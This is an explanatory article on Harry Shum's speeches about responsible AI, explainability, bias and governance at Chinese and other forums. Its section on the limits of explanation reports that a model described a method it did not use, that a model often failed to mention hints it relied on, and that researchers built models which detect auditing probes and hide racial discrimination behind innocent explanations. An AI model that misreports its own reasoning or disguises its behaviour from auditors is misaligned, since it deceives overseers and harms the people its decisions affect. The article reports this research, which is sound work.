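# Harry Shum's speeches on AI ethics and governance at Chinese forums

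## What did Harry Shum say about AI ethics while he was at Microsoft?

Harry Shum (Shen Xiangyang, 沈向洋) is a computer scientist who led Microsoft's work on artificial intelligence until 2020 and has since become a regular speaker on AI ethics and governance at Chinese universities and conferences. He is from Nanjing, studied there and in Hong Kong, and received a doctorate in robotics from Carnegie Mellon University in 1996. He became known for his work in computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. He joined Microsoft's research arm in 1996. According to Microsoft's biography, *Harry Shum*, he moved to Beijing in 1998 as a founding member of the laboratory that became Microsoft Research Asia, and later directed it. He ran product development for the Bing search engine from 2007 to 2013. His last post at Microsoft was executive vice president for Artificial Intelligence and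 Research, which he held until 1 March 2020.

He was also Microsoft's best-known representative in China. According to *Microsoft AI Chief Harry Shum Resigns* (Mo, 2019), people regarded him as the company's informal ambassador there, and in 2016 he became vice president of its joint venture with China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned defence and security company. He next became a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing and marked the appointment with an online lecture, "Engineering Responsible AI", on 5 March 2020, according to Tsinghua University's *沈向洋双聘教授聘任仪式暨“春风讲堂”系列讲座第四讲* (2020). Later that year he founded the International Digital Economy Academy, a research institute in Shenzhen, and in March 2023 he became chairman of the council of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology.

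Three terms recur in his speeches. Responsible AI is Microsoft and Shum's term for putting AI ethics into practice by building systems that are fair, safe, understandable and answerable to people. Algorithmic bias means systematic errors or unequal treatment in a model's output, which often come from its training data, the examples it learned from. AI governance, the broadest term, covers the rules, institutions and agreements that determine how people build and use AI, whether within or between companies and states.

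At Microsoft, Shum mainly argued that engineers should deal with the ethical problems of an AI product before it ships. He said laws would also be necessary, but should wait until the principles were clear.

### The six principles and the foreword

The fullest statement of Microsoft's position is *The Future Computed* (2018), a short book on AI and society. Shum signed its foreword with Brad Smith, then Microsoft's president and chief legal officer. In a blog post of the same title, Smith and Shum (2018) explained that they wrote the foreword and their teams wrote the rest. The foreword is therefore good evidence of what Shum was willing to publicly endorse, while the chapters are company policy.

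Both parts include the six principles: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Transparency and accountability support the other four, since checking whether a system is fair requires some understanding of how it works, and nobody will correct it unless someone is responsible for it.

The book is most useful on fairness. In one example, a program for screening job applicants learns from employment records that most software developers are men, and then favours men, even though the employer wants a more diverse staff. In another, the model is perfectly accurate and the result is still unfair. A bank's system correctly gives a group of loan applicants a 70 percent likelihood of default. If loan officers read that score as "bad credit risk" and reject everyone in the group, they turn away the 30 percent who would have repaid. The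 book recommends training the people who use the system and keeping people primarily accountable for consequential decisions.

Microsoft set up the Aether (AI and Ethics in Engineering and Research) committee to apply the principles in daily work. It brought together senior leaders from engineering, research, consulting and the legal department to draft internal policies, define best practice and help resolve ethical questions arising from the company's research, products and dealings with customers. These tasks are advisory, and Microsoft's description of the committee does not include a power to stop a product.

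In the foreword, Smith and Shum wrote that the central question is "not only what computers can do" but what they should do. They thought it "a safe bet" that programmers would one day have to study ethics, and they raised the idea of a Hippocratic oath for coders. They called it "unrealistic and even misguided" to think that ethical principles and best practices are enough without law, because some people will always use new technology to do harm, as criminals did when they used the post for mail fraud and the telegraph for wire fraud. But they thought governments would be in a good position to legislate only after the technology had matured, society had reached a consensus on principles, and developers had worked out best practices, in that order. They expected this to take more than a couple of years and almost certainly less than two decades.

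That sequence suits companies because it lets them work out the practices that legislators will later write into law. The book cites the history of privacy law as a precedent, but it fits less well than Microsoft suggests because the state was involved from the start. In a 1973 report, a US government department set out the privacy principles that shaped later legislation, and the European Union's Data Protection Directive followed in 1995.

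Shum was blunter in conversation than in writing. In an interview for Axios' *Microsoft tries to write the book on AI* (2018), he said that existing algorithms contained a lot of unintended bias, in the data, the model and the training. "I don't think we today actually have the solution yet," he added. Ideally, he said, Microsoft would have "shipping criteria" for AI, or tests that a system must pass before release, like those the company already applied to accessibility for disabled users. "But we're not there yet," he said. This was the first version of a promise he repeated for more than a year.

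### On stage in Shanghai, September 2018

Eight months later Shum gave a keynote at the first World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), a government-backed event in Shanghai. The record of the speech is press coverage, not a transcript, and is mostly about business. China Daily's *Microsoft plans Shanghai research house* (2018) reported that he announced a new research laboratory in the city and four partnerships, with companies including the drug maker Eli Lilly. In the extract in Synced's *World Artificial Intelligence Conference 2018 Day One* (2018), he attributed AI's progress to data, cloud computing and algorithms. In Microsoft's press release for the new laboratory (2018), he called China "the most innovative and dynamic market in the world today" and praised Shanghai's policies. The release also announced an innovation centre to be run jointly with INESA, a state-owned enterprise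 group.

Shum told the audience that AI should extend human abilities, not replace them, and that its designers needed the right tools and awareness to work "under the guidance of everlasting universal values" (Qian, 2018, *Microsoft to Build AI Lab in Shanghai*). His reason, according to *Business leaders have their say on AI* (Zhang, 2018), was that a computer has no concept of good or evil, so the people who design it must supply one. These points were not specific to a Chinese audience, since *The Future Computed* also gives the three causes of progress, stresses amplifying human ability and refers to "timeless" values. The press accounts do not mention the six principles. Robin Li, the head of the Chinese search company Baidu, did present four principles of AI ethics on the same stage, the first of which was that AI must be safe and controllable.

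Shum also gave an interview to CGTN, China's state-run international broadcaster, which published it as a transcript and an article. The transcript, CGTN's *World A.I. Conference* (2018), has three questions, on the state of AI, its influence and the importance of the Chinese market. Shum mentions governance once, saying that self-driving cars will take years because society must work out the regulation "or even law" as well as the technology. The last two of the nine paragraphs in the article, Xu's *Microsoft* (2018), concern ethics. Shum accepts that worries about lost jobs, privacy and unequal access to technology are legitimate, and he brings up the ethics committee himself, saying, "Just because we can build some technologies doesn't mean we should apply them." He hoped that "in the near future" the committee would review every product and service before it shipped.

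Shum discussed ethics at greater length in a third interview, with the Chinese financial news service Yicai. Zhao and Li (2018), in *China, US to Rule AI Business, Microsoft Smart Lab Chief Says*, quoted him on the need to explain why AI systems produce the results they do, and on errors by automated systems, which he considered as much a social and legal problem as a technical one. They also paraphrased him as supporting more government monitoring of smart technologies. In their paraphrase, the ethics committee already existed to evaluate every product before launch, but in CGTN's direct quotation, which is safer to rely on, Shum only hoped for such a review. He gave road cameras that monitor traffic as an example of how AI helps cities, but did not discuss other ways a city might use them.

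### San Francisco, March 2019

Shum made his best-known statement on AI ethics on 25 March 2019 at EmTech Digital, a conference run by MIT Technology Review. The magazine quoted him as saying that the industry had reached the point "where we need to engineer responsibility into the very fabric of the technology". He acknowledged that the industry had failed to foresee both flaws in its systems and some of the troubling uses people had found for them. He expected harder problems as AI got better at reading emotions, holding conversations and producing stories and pictures. People could use the same abilities to spread fake audio, images and video. *Microsoft will be adding AI ethics to its standard checklist for product release* (Boyle, 2019) also reports a warning about deeper intrusions into personal privacy.

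Shum said Microsoft had improved its face recognition tools by adding altered photographs to its databases that showed a wider variety of skin colours, eyebrows and lighting conditions. This amounts to an admission that the earlier data had been too narrow. The more direct statement that such software had proved bad at identifying people with dark skin is the magazine's, not Shum's.

The MIT Technology Review reporter most likely added the examples that follow Shum's general remark about unforeseen flaws and uses, including the one about Chinese surveillance. The paragraph directly after the remark lists the errors on dark skin, China's use of face recognition cameras to monitor its Uighur Muslim minority and to shame debtors and jaywalkers, a fatal crash involving an Uber self-driving car, and unsafe cancer advice from IBM's Watson system. It neither quotes Shum nor attributes the examples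 to him. Windows Central's *Microsoft AI chief warns of coming AI challenges and ethics risks* credits the examples to the magazine, and Boyle's account of the concerns does not mention China. It would therefore be a mistake to cite the talk as a case of Shum criticising Chinese surveillance.

The magazine reported that Shum "acknowledged that self-regulation won't be enough" and then described other people's calls for tighter rules. In the remarks it quoted, Shum's remedies were cooperation between academia and industry, and educating consumers about where the content they see comes from. The 2018 foreword, which carries his name, is a better source for an explicit call for new laws.

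Shum also promised that Microsoft would "one day very soon" add an ethics review to the checklist of privacy, security and accessibility audits that every new product had to pass before release. This gave a rough timeframe for a review that had been an ideal in January 2018 and a hope that September.

Microsoft did build such a process, though it published it only after Shum had left, and the process has more levels of review than a single checklist item would suggest. The second version of Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, released in June 2022, requires an impact assessment for every AI system. A team must describe the likely effects on people, organisations and society early on, usually while still defining the product. Reviewers must approve the assessment before development starts, and the team must update it at least once a year, whenever it adds a new intended use, and before each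 new release stage. High-impact cases go to a separate "sensitive uses" process. Microsoft (2022) applied particular scrutiny to systems that purport to infer people's emotions, one of the abilities Shum had singled out three years earlier.

Microsoft still does not centrally review every AI system. Microsoft's *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes oversight before deployment for high-impact and higher-risk uses and for releases of generative AI, which produces text or images. The company's current *Responsible AI Transparency Report* keeps the 2018 principles and adds a central check that teams have dealt with the risks before release. On paper, Microsoft has kept most of the promise, because every AI system gets an assessment and the riskier ones get a central review. This evidence is Microsoft's account of its own rules, so it does not show how strictly its teams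 follow them.

### The Beijing laboratory and the military university

The hardest challenge to the message came in April 2019, less than three weeks after the San Francisco talk. The Financial Times reported that researchers at Microsoft Research Asia, the laboratory Shum had helped to found, had written three papers with academics affiliated with the National University of Defense Technology. China's top military body, the Central Military Commission, controls that university. The Irish Times also ran the story, under the headline *Microsoft worked with Chinese military university on AI*. The papers came out between March and November 2018, the year of *The Future Computed* and Shum's keynote in Shanghai.

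One paper presented a method for reconstructing a person's surroundings, including parts outside the camera's view, from an image of their face. Pedro Domingos, a professor of AI at the University of Washington, said an intelligence agency could use it to learn where people of interest had been. Another paper was about machine reading, which lets computers analyse online text. Elsa Kania, a specialist in Chinese military technology, said it could be used for censorship. Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology policy, saw "red flags" in the combination of the technology, the authors' affiliations and the Chinese government's known use of such tools to detain minorities in Xinjiang.

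Microsoft replied that its researchers do fundamental research with leading scholars around the world, that the work was "guided by our principles" and complied with US and local law, and that the company published it so that everyone could benefit. Outside experts gave this some support. In an AFP report carried by Hong Kong Free Press (2019), Andy Chun of City University of Hong Kong noted that open papers let anyone replicate and build on the results. Yu Zhou of Vassar College said the laboratory tended to work on long-term questions far from application, and that AI researchers could hardly avoid a country that had advanced the field so much.

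The critics had shown what the methods could do, but neither report named a surveillance system that used them. Feldstein (2019), in *How Artificial Intelligence Systems Could Threaten Democracy*, went further than this evidence when he wrote that Microsoft had "teamed up" with the university to develop AI systems, a partnership that two US senators condemned. Publishing the research openly only partly answers the criticism, because the Chinese security services can read the papers too, and joint authorship passes on know-how that a published text does not. AFP also raised a more direct link. SenseNets, a Chinese firm whose leaked database tracked 2.6 million people in Xinjiang, had listed Microsoft as a partner, and Microsoft declined to comment.

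The dispute also exposed a gap in Shum's promise. An ethics review before product release would not have covered these papers, because they were not products. The Aether committee could have reviewed them, since its remit included research, but the company's published replies do not mention the committee. The two news reports contain no response from Shum, although he led the organisation that included Microsoft Research, the Beijing laboratory's parent. That August he was on the programme in Shanghai again, as a keynote speaker at Microsoft Research Asia's annual conference. Microsoft's *Computing in the 21st Century 2019* (2019) records that the laboratory held the conference alongside WAIC that year, under the theme "AI for All".

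## What did he argue in his 2020 Tsinghua lecture?

Shum argued that AI systems already make decisions nobody can explain, that accurate results do not make this acceptable, and that engineers need working methods to deal with it because principles are no longer enough. The lecture, "Engineering Responsible AI", is the fullest statement of his own view. He gave it on 5 March 2020, days after leaving his executive post at Microsoft, though Synced (2020) reported that he would stay connected to Microsoft Research as a visiting researcher.

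He spoke in English by video from Seattle, after a ceremony at which Tsinghua appointed him adjunct professor for the second time. The first appointment was in 2005, according to Tsinghua University's *Dr. Harry Shum Appointed as Adjunct Professor by Tsinghua*. The lecture was the fourth in a series the university started in response to the coronavirus epidemic, and undergraduates could count it towards a course, according to Tsinghua University's *第3周(周四)《文化素质教育讲座》课程预告* (2020). The China Daily article *AI research opens new opportunities* (Wang, 2020) put the audience at more than 700,000, even without Chinese subtitles. Such figures usually include everyone who opened the stream, so far fewer people probably followed the whole talk.

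The main sources are the abstract, Wang's article and a longer piece from Science and Technology Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, available on Huanqiu as *要取信于人 AI得打开决策“黑箱”*. Tsinghua's account after the event repeats the abstract almost word for word, so it does not independently confirm what Shum covered. The Science and Technology Daily piece mixes his words with those of the reporter and an Alibaba security engineer. Shum (2020) gave a very similar talk, *Explaining AI*, to an audience of the American venture capital firm a16z, which posted the recording as a podcast that January. The full transcript of that talk helps to show which examples are his own.

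One quotation in the Chinese article is almost certainly wrong. In it, Shum says that explanations of how an AI system works are most likely to damage users' trust, and then that the same information helps people notice bias and errors. The passage closely follows the 2018 book *The Future Computed*, in which Microsoft wrote that such explanations were most likely to "engender" trust. The translator probably read "engender" as "endanger". The overlap also suggests that some of the article's quotations come from the book rather than the lecture.

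### From principles to practice

According to Wang, Shum said, "AI is already making decisions we don't understand." He called such systems black boxes, meaning that people can see the inputs and outputs but not the reasons in between. Huanqiu reports that he also used a Chinese expression about knowing why something is so, as well as that it is so. Deep learning models are hard to explain because they learn from examples by adjusting millions or billions of numbers, called parameters, and no single parameter corresponds to a reason a person could read.

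He then argued that accuracy is not enough. Even if a black box predicts correctly, he said, people do not know when to trust it or what to learn from it, and for high-stakes decisions they need to know the cause. This is a sound point, because a model's accuracy is an average over the cases its developers tested. A doctor who knows that a model is right 95 percent of the time still does not know whether it is right about a particular patient, or whether it will work as well in a different hospital.

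Shum's last point, in the abstract published in Tsinghua University's *Engineering Responsible AI* (2020), was that "principles alone are no longer enough" and that industry, academia and government had to act now. His examples were all things that companies do: research on explainable AI, datasheets, checklists, an internal ethics committee that guides product releases, and sharing best practices through the Partnership on AI, an organisation of companies and non-profits. He gave government no specific task in the abstract, and the press accounts do not mention one either. In 2018 he and Smith had placed best practices before law, and his 2020 examples were still at the best-practices stage.

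Datasheets and checklists are borrowed from other industries. An electronic component comes with a sheet listing its properties and safe operating conditions. In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Gebru and colleagues proposed the same for training data. The sheet records who collected the data and why, which groups of people it covers, and which uses would be unsuitable. A checklist makes a team go through such questions before release, but teams can easily treat it as a formality. In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020), Madaio and colleagues developed a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners and warned that companies may misuse checklists that do not fit how their teams work.

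### How to explain one prediction

In his medical example, Shum described a model that predicts whether a patient has flu. He said that if the model gives only a probability or the word "positive", it is of little use to the doctor, even if it is right. Huanqiu describes a solution called feature attribution, which gives each piece of information a weight showing how much it counted for or against the prediction. In the example, headache and sneezing count towards flu, headache more strongly, and the absence of fatigue counts against it.

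Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model gives a 90 percent probability of flu. An explanation might start from 60 percent, add 25 points for the headache and 15 for the sneezing, and subtract 10 because the patient is not tired. A doctor who knows that this patient often has migraines can then see that the headache, which added the most, is weak evidence, which the 90 percent figure alone would not show.

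The example comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *"Why Should I Trust You?"*, the paper that introduced a method called LIME. The method needs no access to the inside of the model. It makes many altered copies of the patient's record, with some symptoms removed, and runs the black box on each. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving most importance to the copies closest to the real patient:

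predicted risk ≈ w₀ + w₁ × headache + w₂ × sneezing + w₃ × no fatigue

The explanation consists of the weights w₁ to w₃, which describe how the model behaves around this patient and may be quite different for another. The three authors were at the University of Washington when they published the approach, though Huanqiu credits it to Microsoft Research. Ribeiro later joined Microsoft Research, which may explain the mistake.

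The article's other well-known example comes from the same paper, though the reporter doesn't attribute it to Shum. A model that distinguishes wolves from huskies gets only one of six photographs wrong, but it relies on snow in the background. Ribeiro and colleagues trained this bad model on purpose, using pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, to find out whether people would notice. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten of the students trusted the model at first, but only three did after seeing which parts of each picture had driven the prediction. The experiment is small and the case artificial, but it supports Shum's claim that explanations help people decide when to trust a model.

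### How to audit a model from outside

LIME requires running the model many times, which the owner of a commercial system may not allow. Shum described a method for this situation, Distill-and-Compare, by his Microsoft colleague Rich Caruana and others. Distillation means training a "student" model to imitate a "teacher". Developers mostly use it to make cheaper models, such as DistilBERT, a smaller version of Google's language model BERT (Quanta Magazine). *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2018) used it to inspect models.

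Their method needs a set of past cases with the black box's scores and the real outcomes. For a lender, these would be old loan applications, the risk score each received, and whether the borrower repaid. The auditors train one transparent model to predict the scores and another, of the same type, to predict the outcomes. Both have a form that people can read, roughly:

risk = f₁(age) + f₂(income) + f₃(district) + …

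The auditors can plot each f as a curve, which lets them compare the two models one factor at a time. If living in a certain district adds 12 points in the model trained on scores but only 2 in the model trained on repayments, the lender's system is probably penalising that district more than the borrowers' record justifies.

Tan and colleagues tried this on several datasets, including one on COMPAS, a program American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. They also devised a statistical test for missing information and concluded that their COMPAS data probably lacked something the program used. This seriously limits any outside audit, since the student model can only learn from factors the auditors have. The outcome data can also be misleading, because data on reoffending usually records arrests, which depend partly on where the police patrol.

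### Bias in faces and words

Shum told the Tsinghua audience that explanation methods can also help engineers find bias that a system may have inherited from its training data, and that "such biases, if detected, can be corrected with additional training". Wang, the reporter, illustrates this with two studies, without attributing the descriptions to Shum.

One is Buolamwini and Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018), a test of three commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The researchers assembled 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries so that the set included enough women and enough people with dark skin. They classified skin tone on a scale used by dermatologists. The overall results, which AI News (2019) also reported, looked respectable, but the results for separate groups did not.

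| System | Overall accuracy | Error rate, lighter-skinned men | Error rate, darker-skinned women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 93.7% | 0.0% | 20.8% |
| Face++ | 90.0% | 0.8% | 34.5% |
| IBM | 87.9% | 0.3% | 34.7% |

There is no good evidence that Shum cited this study. It does not appear in the a16z transcript or the lecture's abstract, and Wang does not attribute it to him. The study fits his argument about accuracy very well, since an overall accuracy of 93.7 percent included an error rate of about one in five for one group. It fits his argument about explanation less well, because Buolamwini and Gebru found the bias by choosing better test photographs, without examining how the systems worked internally.

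The follow-up study supports his optimism about correction, at least for this kind of problem. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested the three systems and found that Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5 percent. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named, had error rates of 31 and 23 percent for the same group. Public embarrassment probably contributed as much to the improvement as technical work did.

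Shum very likely did cite the other study, because he had discussed it at length in the a16z talk. It concerns word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of hundreds of numbers that mark a point in space. Words with similar meanings lie close together, and pairs of words related in similar ways are separated in similar directions. In Shum's example, Cupertino is to Apple as Redmond is to Microsoft. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, used these relationships to look for gender stereotypes in an embedding that Google had trained on news articles. Shum presented the results as a quiz that matched "she" and "he" with nurse and doctor, then with homemaker and computer programmer. Wang calls the embedding Microsoft's own system, but Shum said clearly that the data came from Google.

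The researchers' proposed remedy is to find the direction in the space that separates "she" from "he", and remove it from words that should be neutral. If w is the list of numbers for "brilliant" and g is the gender direction, scaled to length one, the corrected word is w − (w · g)g. Shum described this as squashing one axis of a chart. The correction removes less bias than it appears to. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019), which appeared before either of Shum's talks, showed that words with the same stereotype still cluster together after the correction, so a program can still tell which ones were "male" and "female".

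### How well the argument holds up

Shum's argument depends on explanations describing the model accurately, and they may not. LIME fits a simple formula to a complicated system, and the formula can be wrong. A model can also be built to fool it. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack and colleagues built models that based decisions on race but produced innocent-looking explanations. The models could detect LIME's altered records, which look slightly unnatural, and applied a harmless rule to them while still discriminating against real people. Slack's team presented the work a month before the Tsinghua lecture. A regulator who accepted such explanations from a company with something to hide would be worse off than one who had no explanations.

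Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, makes a more general objection in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argues that if an explanation matched a black box model perfectly, it would equal the model, and nobody would need the black box. She therefore recommends using models that are understandable from the start for important decisions.

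Shum said that researchers often have to compromise between accuracy and explainability. In the a16z talk he drew this as a chart, with simple models at the explainable end and large, accurate ones at the other. Rudin calls the trade-off a myth for many problems, particularly those where the data is a table of meaningful facts such as age, income or test results. Some of the best evidence for her view comes from Caruana, whose work Shum recommended. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana and colleagues predicted which pneumonia patients would die, and their transparent model did slightly better than a random forest, a standard method that is much harder to read. They could also see from the model that asthma looked protective in the data, because asthma patients went straight to intensive care and fewer of them died. A hospital that relied on the prediction might have sent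 those patients home.

Rudin's argument is stronger for the cases Shum cared about most. Flu symptoms and credit applications can be recorded in tables, and a transparent model should be the first choice for that kind of data. There is a real trade-off between accuracy and transparency for photographs, speech and free text, where nobody has found simple models that match deep learning. Shum mentioned transparent models in the a16z talk, naming the type that Caruana used, but said that most of the field's effort went into explaining accurate black boxes after the fact.

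Since then the models have become far larger. A chart in Xie (2022), *Responsible AI Research at MSR Asia*, shows language models growing from 94 million parameters in 2018 to 530 billion, and Xie lists among the challenges that big models are "too complex to explain". Researchers have made some progress with tools called sparse autoencoders, which pick out recognisable concepts in a model's internal activity. MIT Technology Review included this work in its ten breakthrough technologies for 2026, according to Jointings. Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the rough size of the answer while another works out the last digit. When asked how it did the sum, the model instead described carrying the one, as children learn at school. The tracing method gave the researchers a satisfying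 insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it explained only a small part of what the model was doing. Nor can researchers rely on a model's own written reasoning. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, slipped hints into questions and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint in 25 percent of the cases where it had used one. These models do not yet meet the standard Shum set in 2020, that every important decision should come with its reasons.

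### Earlier and later versions of the talk

The a16z talk probably dates from November 2019, when Shum still led Microsoft's AI work, because he mentions complaints about the Apple Card from "a few days ago". A software developer had said on Twitter that the card gave him a much higher credit limit than his wife. Shum thought AI bias was very likely the cause. New York's financial regulator investigated and in 2021 reported no unlawful discrimination, but it criticised the bank for explaining its decisions poorly, so the episode supports the need for explanation more than his suspicion of bias.

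Shum repeated much of that talk at Tsinghua, including the remark that people today are the first generation to live with AI, but the a16z version was more commercial. He spent the first part on Microsoft's technical records and its chatbot Xiaoice, which had helped a Japanese retail chain hand out a million coupons in 13 hours. He did not discuss principles, datasheets or an ethics committee. He gave three reasons for explainable AI, saying that it helps people use AI as a tool, lets them judge whether to trust a decision, and lets developers see where the errors are. On trust, he warned that medical or even military decisions based on AI "can be deadly". The accounts of the Tsinghua lecture do not include the military example, but they are too short to show that he left it out.

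The endings also differ. To the a16z audience he said, "we cannot accept a future where AI is making decisions that we cannot explain". At Tsinghua, according to Wang, he asked, "Can we accept a future in which AI is making decisions we cannot explain?" Everything before the question points to the same answer he gave the a16z audience, and a question is a natural way to end a university lecture. He also told the students that they would have to live with AI but could choose how to build and use it.

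Shum gave the lecture again under the same title on 25 January 2022, online, for the Hong Kong Polytechnic University (PolyU). PolyU's *Distinguished Speaker Series* (2022) reports more than 200 participants. He repeated his central claim that principles are no longer enough and his call on industry, academia and government. In the PolyU abstract, he was a little more careful about AI's abilities. In 2020 he had written that AI was approaching human parity in "speech, vision, language and knowledge". In 2022 he left out "knowledge" and added that the parity was on benchmark data sets, which are standard tests rather than real work.

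The practical advice had become narrower. The abstract no longer mentioned datasheets, checklists, the ethics committee or the Partnership on AI, and instead covered correcting word embeddings and tools for analysing where a model's errors occur. *Engineering Responsible AI*, an undated announcement from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, where he was by then a professor-at-large, has the same text. The advice most likely changed because he no longer led a corporate AI division that could adopt such procedures, and was speaking to researchers who could work on the technical problems. He still used examples from Microsoft, which he had left almost two years earlier.

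## What part has he played in the governance dialogues at Chinese forums?

Shum has mostly hosted these dialogues. In the best-documented ones, in 2020, 2021 and 2025, he asked the questions, and nearly all the governance views the press reported came from his guests. Two of the three dialogues took place at WAIC in Shanghai, which has changed a great deal since he spoke there for Microsoft in 2018.

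### From trade fair to diplomatic event

WAIC is a government event run by nine national ministries and commissions, including the Foreign Ministry, and Shanghai's city government (People's Daily Online, 2026). It began as both a trade fair and a research meeting, and the trade fair has kept growing. The 2026 conference had 1,117 exhibitors and more than 300 robots, according to China Daily's *AI integration, wider use will empower industries* (2026).

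The conference later took on a diplomatic role. In 2024 the organisers added "High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance" to its name and issued a declaration on the subject, according to China Daily. In 2025 Premier Li Qiang gave the keynote speech and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, to be based in Shanghai (Geopolitechs, 2025). Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it on 16 July 2026. Xi Jinping opened the conference the next day, his first appearance at the ceremony, according to the Taiwanese broadcaster PTS (2026), which added that foreign media saw the new organisation as part of China's rivalry with the United States. The president of Kazakhstan, the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand and the UN secretary-general also spoke, and Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports that all of them praised China's role in AI governance.

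Shum began appearing regularly at the opening ceremony in 2021. Yicai's *Scientific and Technological Cooperation in the Age of AI* lists his "fireside chats" there up to 2023.

| Year | Shum's part at WAIC | Guests |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Keynote for Microsoft | – |
| 2019 | Keynote at Microsoft's own conference, held alongside | – |
| 2020 | No appearance found | – |
| 2021 | Opening conversation | Henry Kissinger, Joshua Cooper Ramo |
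| 2022 | Opening conversation | Shing-Tung Yau, mathematician |
| 2023 | Opening conversation | Saifur Rahman, president of the engineers' association IEEE |
| 2024 | No appearance found | – |
| 2025 | Opening conversation | Eric Schmidt |
| 2026 | No appearance found | – |

Yicai's list may be incomplete, so the gap in 2020 is uncertain. Despite the gap in 2024, he was still speaking in Shanghai that year, since Huanqiu reported his keynote at another conference there in September. In 2026, speeches by national leaders probably left less room for a fireside chat.

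### The ethics session of November 2020

The fullest record of Shum as a host comes from a different event, the second World Forum on Science and Technology for Development, where he moderated the session on the ethics of new technology. The Chinese journal *Science & Technology Review* printed an edited version in 2021. The session covered more than AI, and several guests talked more about gene editing, two years after a Chinese scientist had announced the birth of gene-edited babies.

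In the printed version Shum asks six questions:

1. What ethical problems do new technologies raise, and what risks do they bring?
2. How do countries with different cultures, and at different stages of development, see these problems differently?
3. How can countries cooperate better on the ethics of science and technology, and what are the main obstacles?
4. What should we do to build a global system of governance?
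5. How can scientists meet their responsibilities and involve the public?
6. How do technology companies understand governance and ethics?

Gong Ke, president of the World Federation of Engineering Organizations, named three kinds of risk: effects that nobody can control, violations of people's rights, and unclear responsibility, for example when a driverless car crashes. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, worried that AI would worsen existing discrimination. Qiao Jie, a specialist in reproductive medicine, wanted checks before, during and after each research project, but warned that too much control could stop the research.

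The guests disagreed about how much culture matters. The neuroscientist Mu-ming Poo thought it mattered a great deal, because people have different ideas of when life begins and so want different rules for research on embryos. Gong's federation had compared the AI principles of many universities and countries and found them very similar. Gong thought the differences came mainly from levels of development. Some countries put data protection first, while some developing countries want to open and share data first, because otherwise they have little to protect.

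Peter-Paul Verbeek, who convened UNESCO's committee on AI ethics, saw competition between countries and their limited understanding of each other's ethical frameworks as obstacles to cooperation. He wanted shared tools for assessing how a technology will affect society.

Xue Lan, dean of Tsinghua's Schwarzman College, told the session that eminent Western scientists used to meet and write a declaration, and everyone else would follow it. He argued that this no longer works because there are too many researchers in too many places. The number of papers on gene editing rose from 7 in 2012 to 2,750 in 2018, with more than 36,000 authors in 92 countries. His team surveyed these authors about the 60 or more declarations on gene editing. Of the few who replied, 40 percent had never heard of the declarations and only 20 percent had really studied them. Those who didn't reply probably knew even less.

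Xue said AI had similar problems. His figures support what Shum had told the Tsinghua audience that March, that principles alone were no longer enough. But Shum had mostly proposed tools and procedures for companies, while Xue wanted international bodies that would include companies, scientists' organisations and more developing countries.

Horvitz answered the question about companies by describing Microsoft's Aether committee, which by then had several working groups on subjects such as fairness and transparency. He said such a programme needs many teams and support from top management. The Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi is on the guest list, but the journal prints no answer from him.

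In his short remarks, Shum observed that East Asian robots tend to be cute and Western ones more violent. He said that scientists must understand where technology should stop, and that international cooperation is compulsory despite differences between countries. He called ethical governance the responsibility of the scientific community, which needs the public's understanding and participation. He ended by quoting Kant's principle that people are ends and not tools, and added that technology should not be an end in itself either. His remark about scientists' responsibility is the most revealing of his views, because it extends to all scientists what he had said about engineers at Microsoft. He did not say what should happen when scientists fail to meet this responsibility.

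### Who questioned Horvitz?

*On Responsibilities and Ethics with the Development and Fielding of AI* contains an English transcript of Horvitz's answers with Chinese subtitles. An unnamed person asks him why companies, governments and societies should care about AI ethics, how Chinese companies can get more involved in the Partnership on AI, and what he has learned from leading Aether.

Shum may well be the questioner, but the transcript does not prove it. The answers closely match those in the journal, and Horvitz ends by thanking "Harry" and the organising committee. He also says he set up Aether with Shum and Brad Smith, so Shum would have known what to ask. However, the questions differ from those attributed to Shum in the journal, and two are much more specific. Horvitz probably recorded his answers in advance, in which case the organisers could have written the questions.

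When asked about Chinese companies, Horvitz replied that Baidu had been the first to join the Partnership and that others could apply through its website. Baidu had left a few months earlier.

The transcript also includes a remark that the journal cut. Horvitz listed among his concerns "potential threats to civil liberties that new forms of surveillance could power". The Chinese subtitles translate this in full, but nobody mentions surveillance in the printed session. The editors shortened all of his answers, so they may have cut the remark just to save space. Even so, the printed record of a Chinese forum can leave out a sensitive point that a speaker made.

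### Kissinger in 2021

Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, spoke to WAIC by video on 8 July 2021, aged 98. The next day was the fiftieth anniversary of his secret trip to Beijing, which prepared the way for normal relations between the US and China. Yicai lists Joshua Cooper Ramo, a senior adviser at Kissinger's consulting firm, as Shum's other guest.

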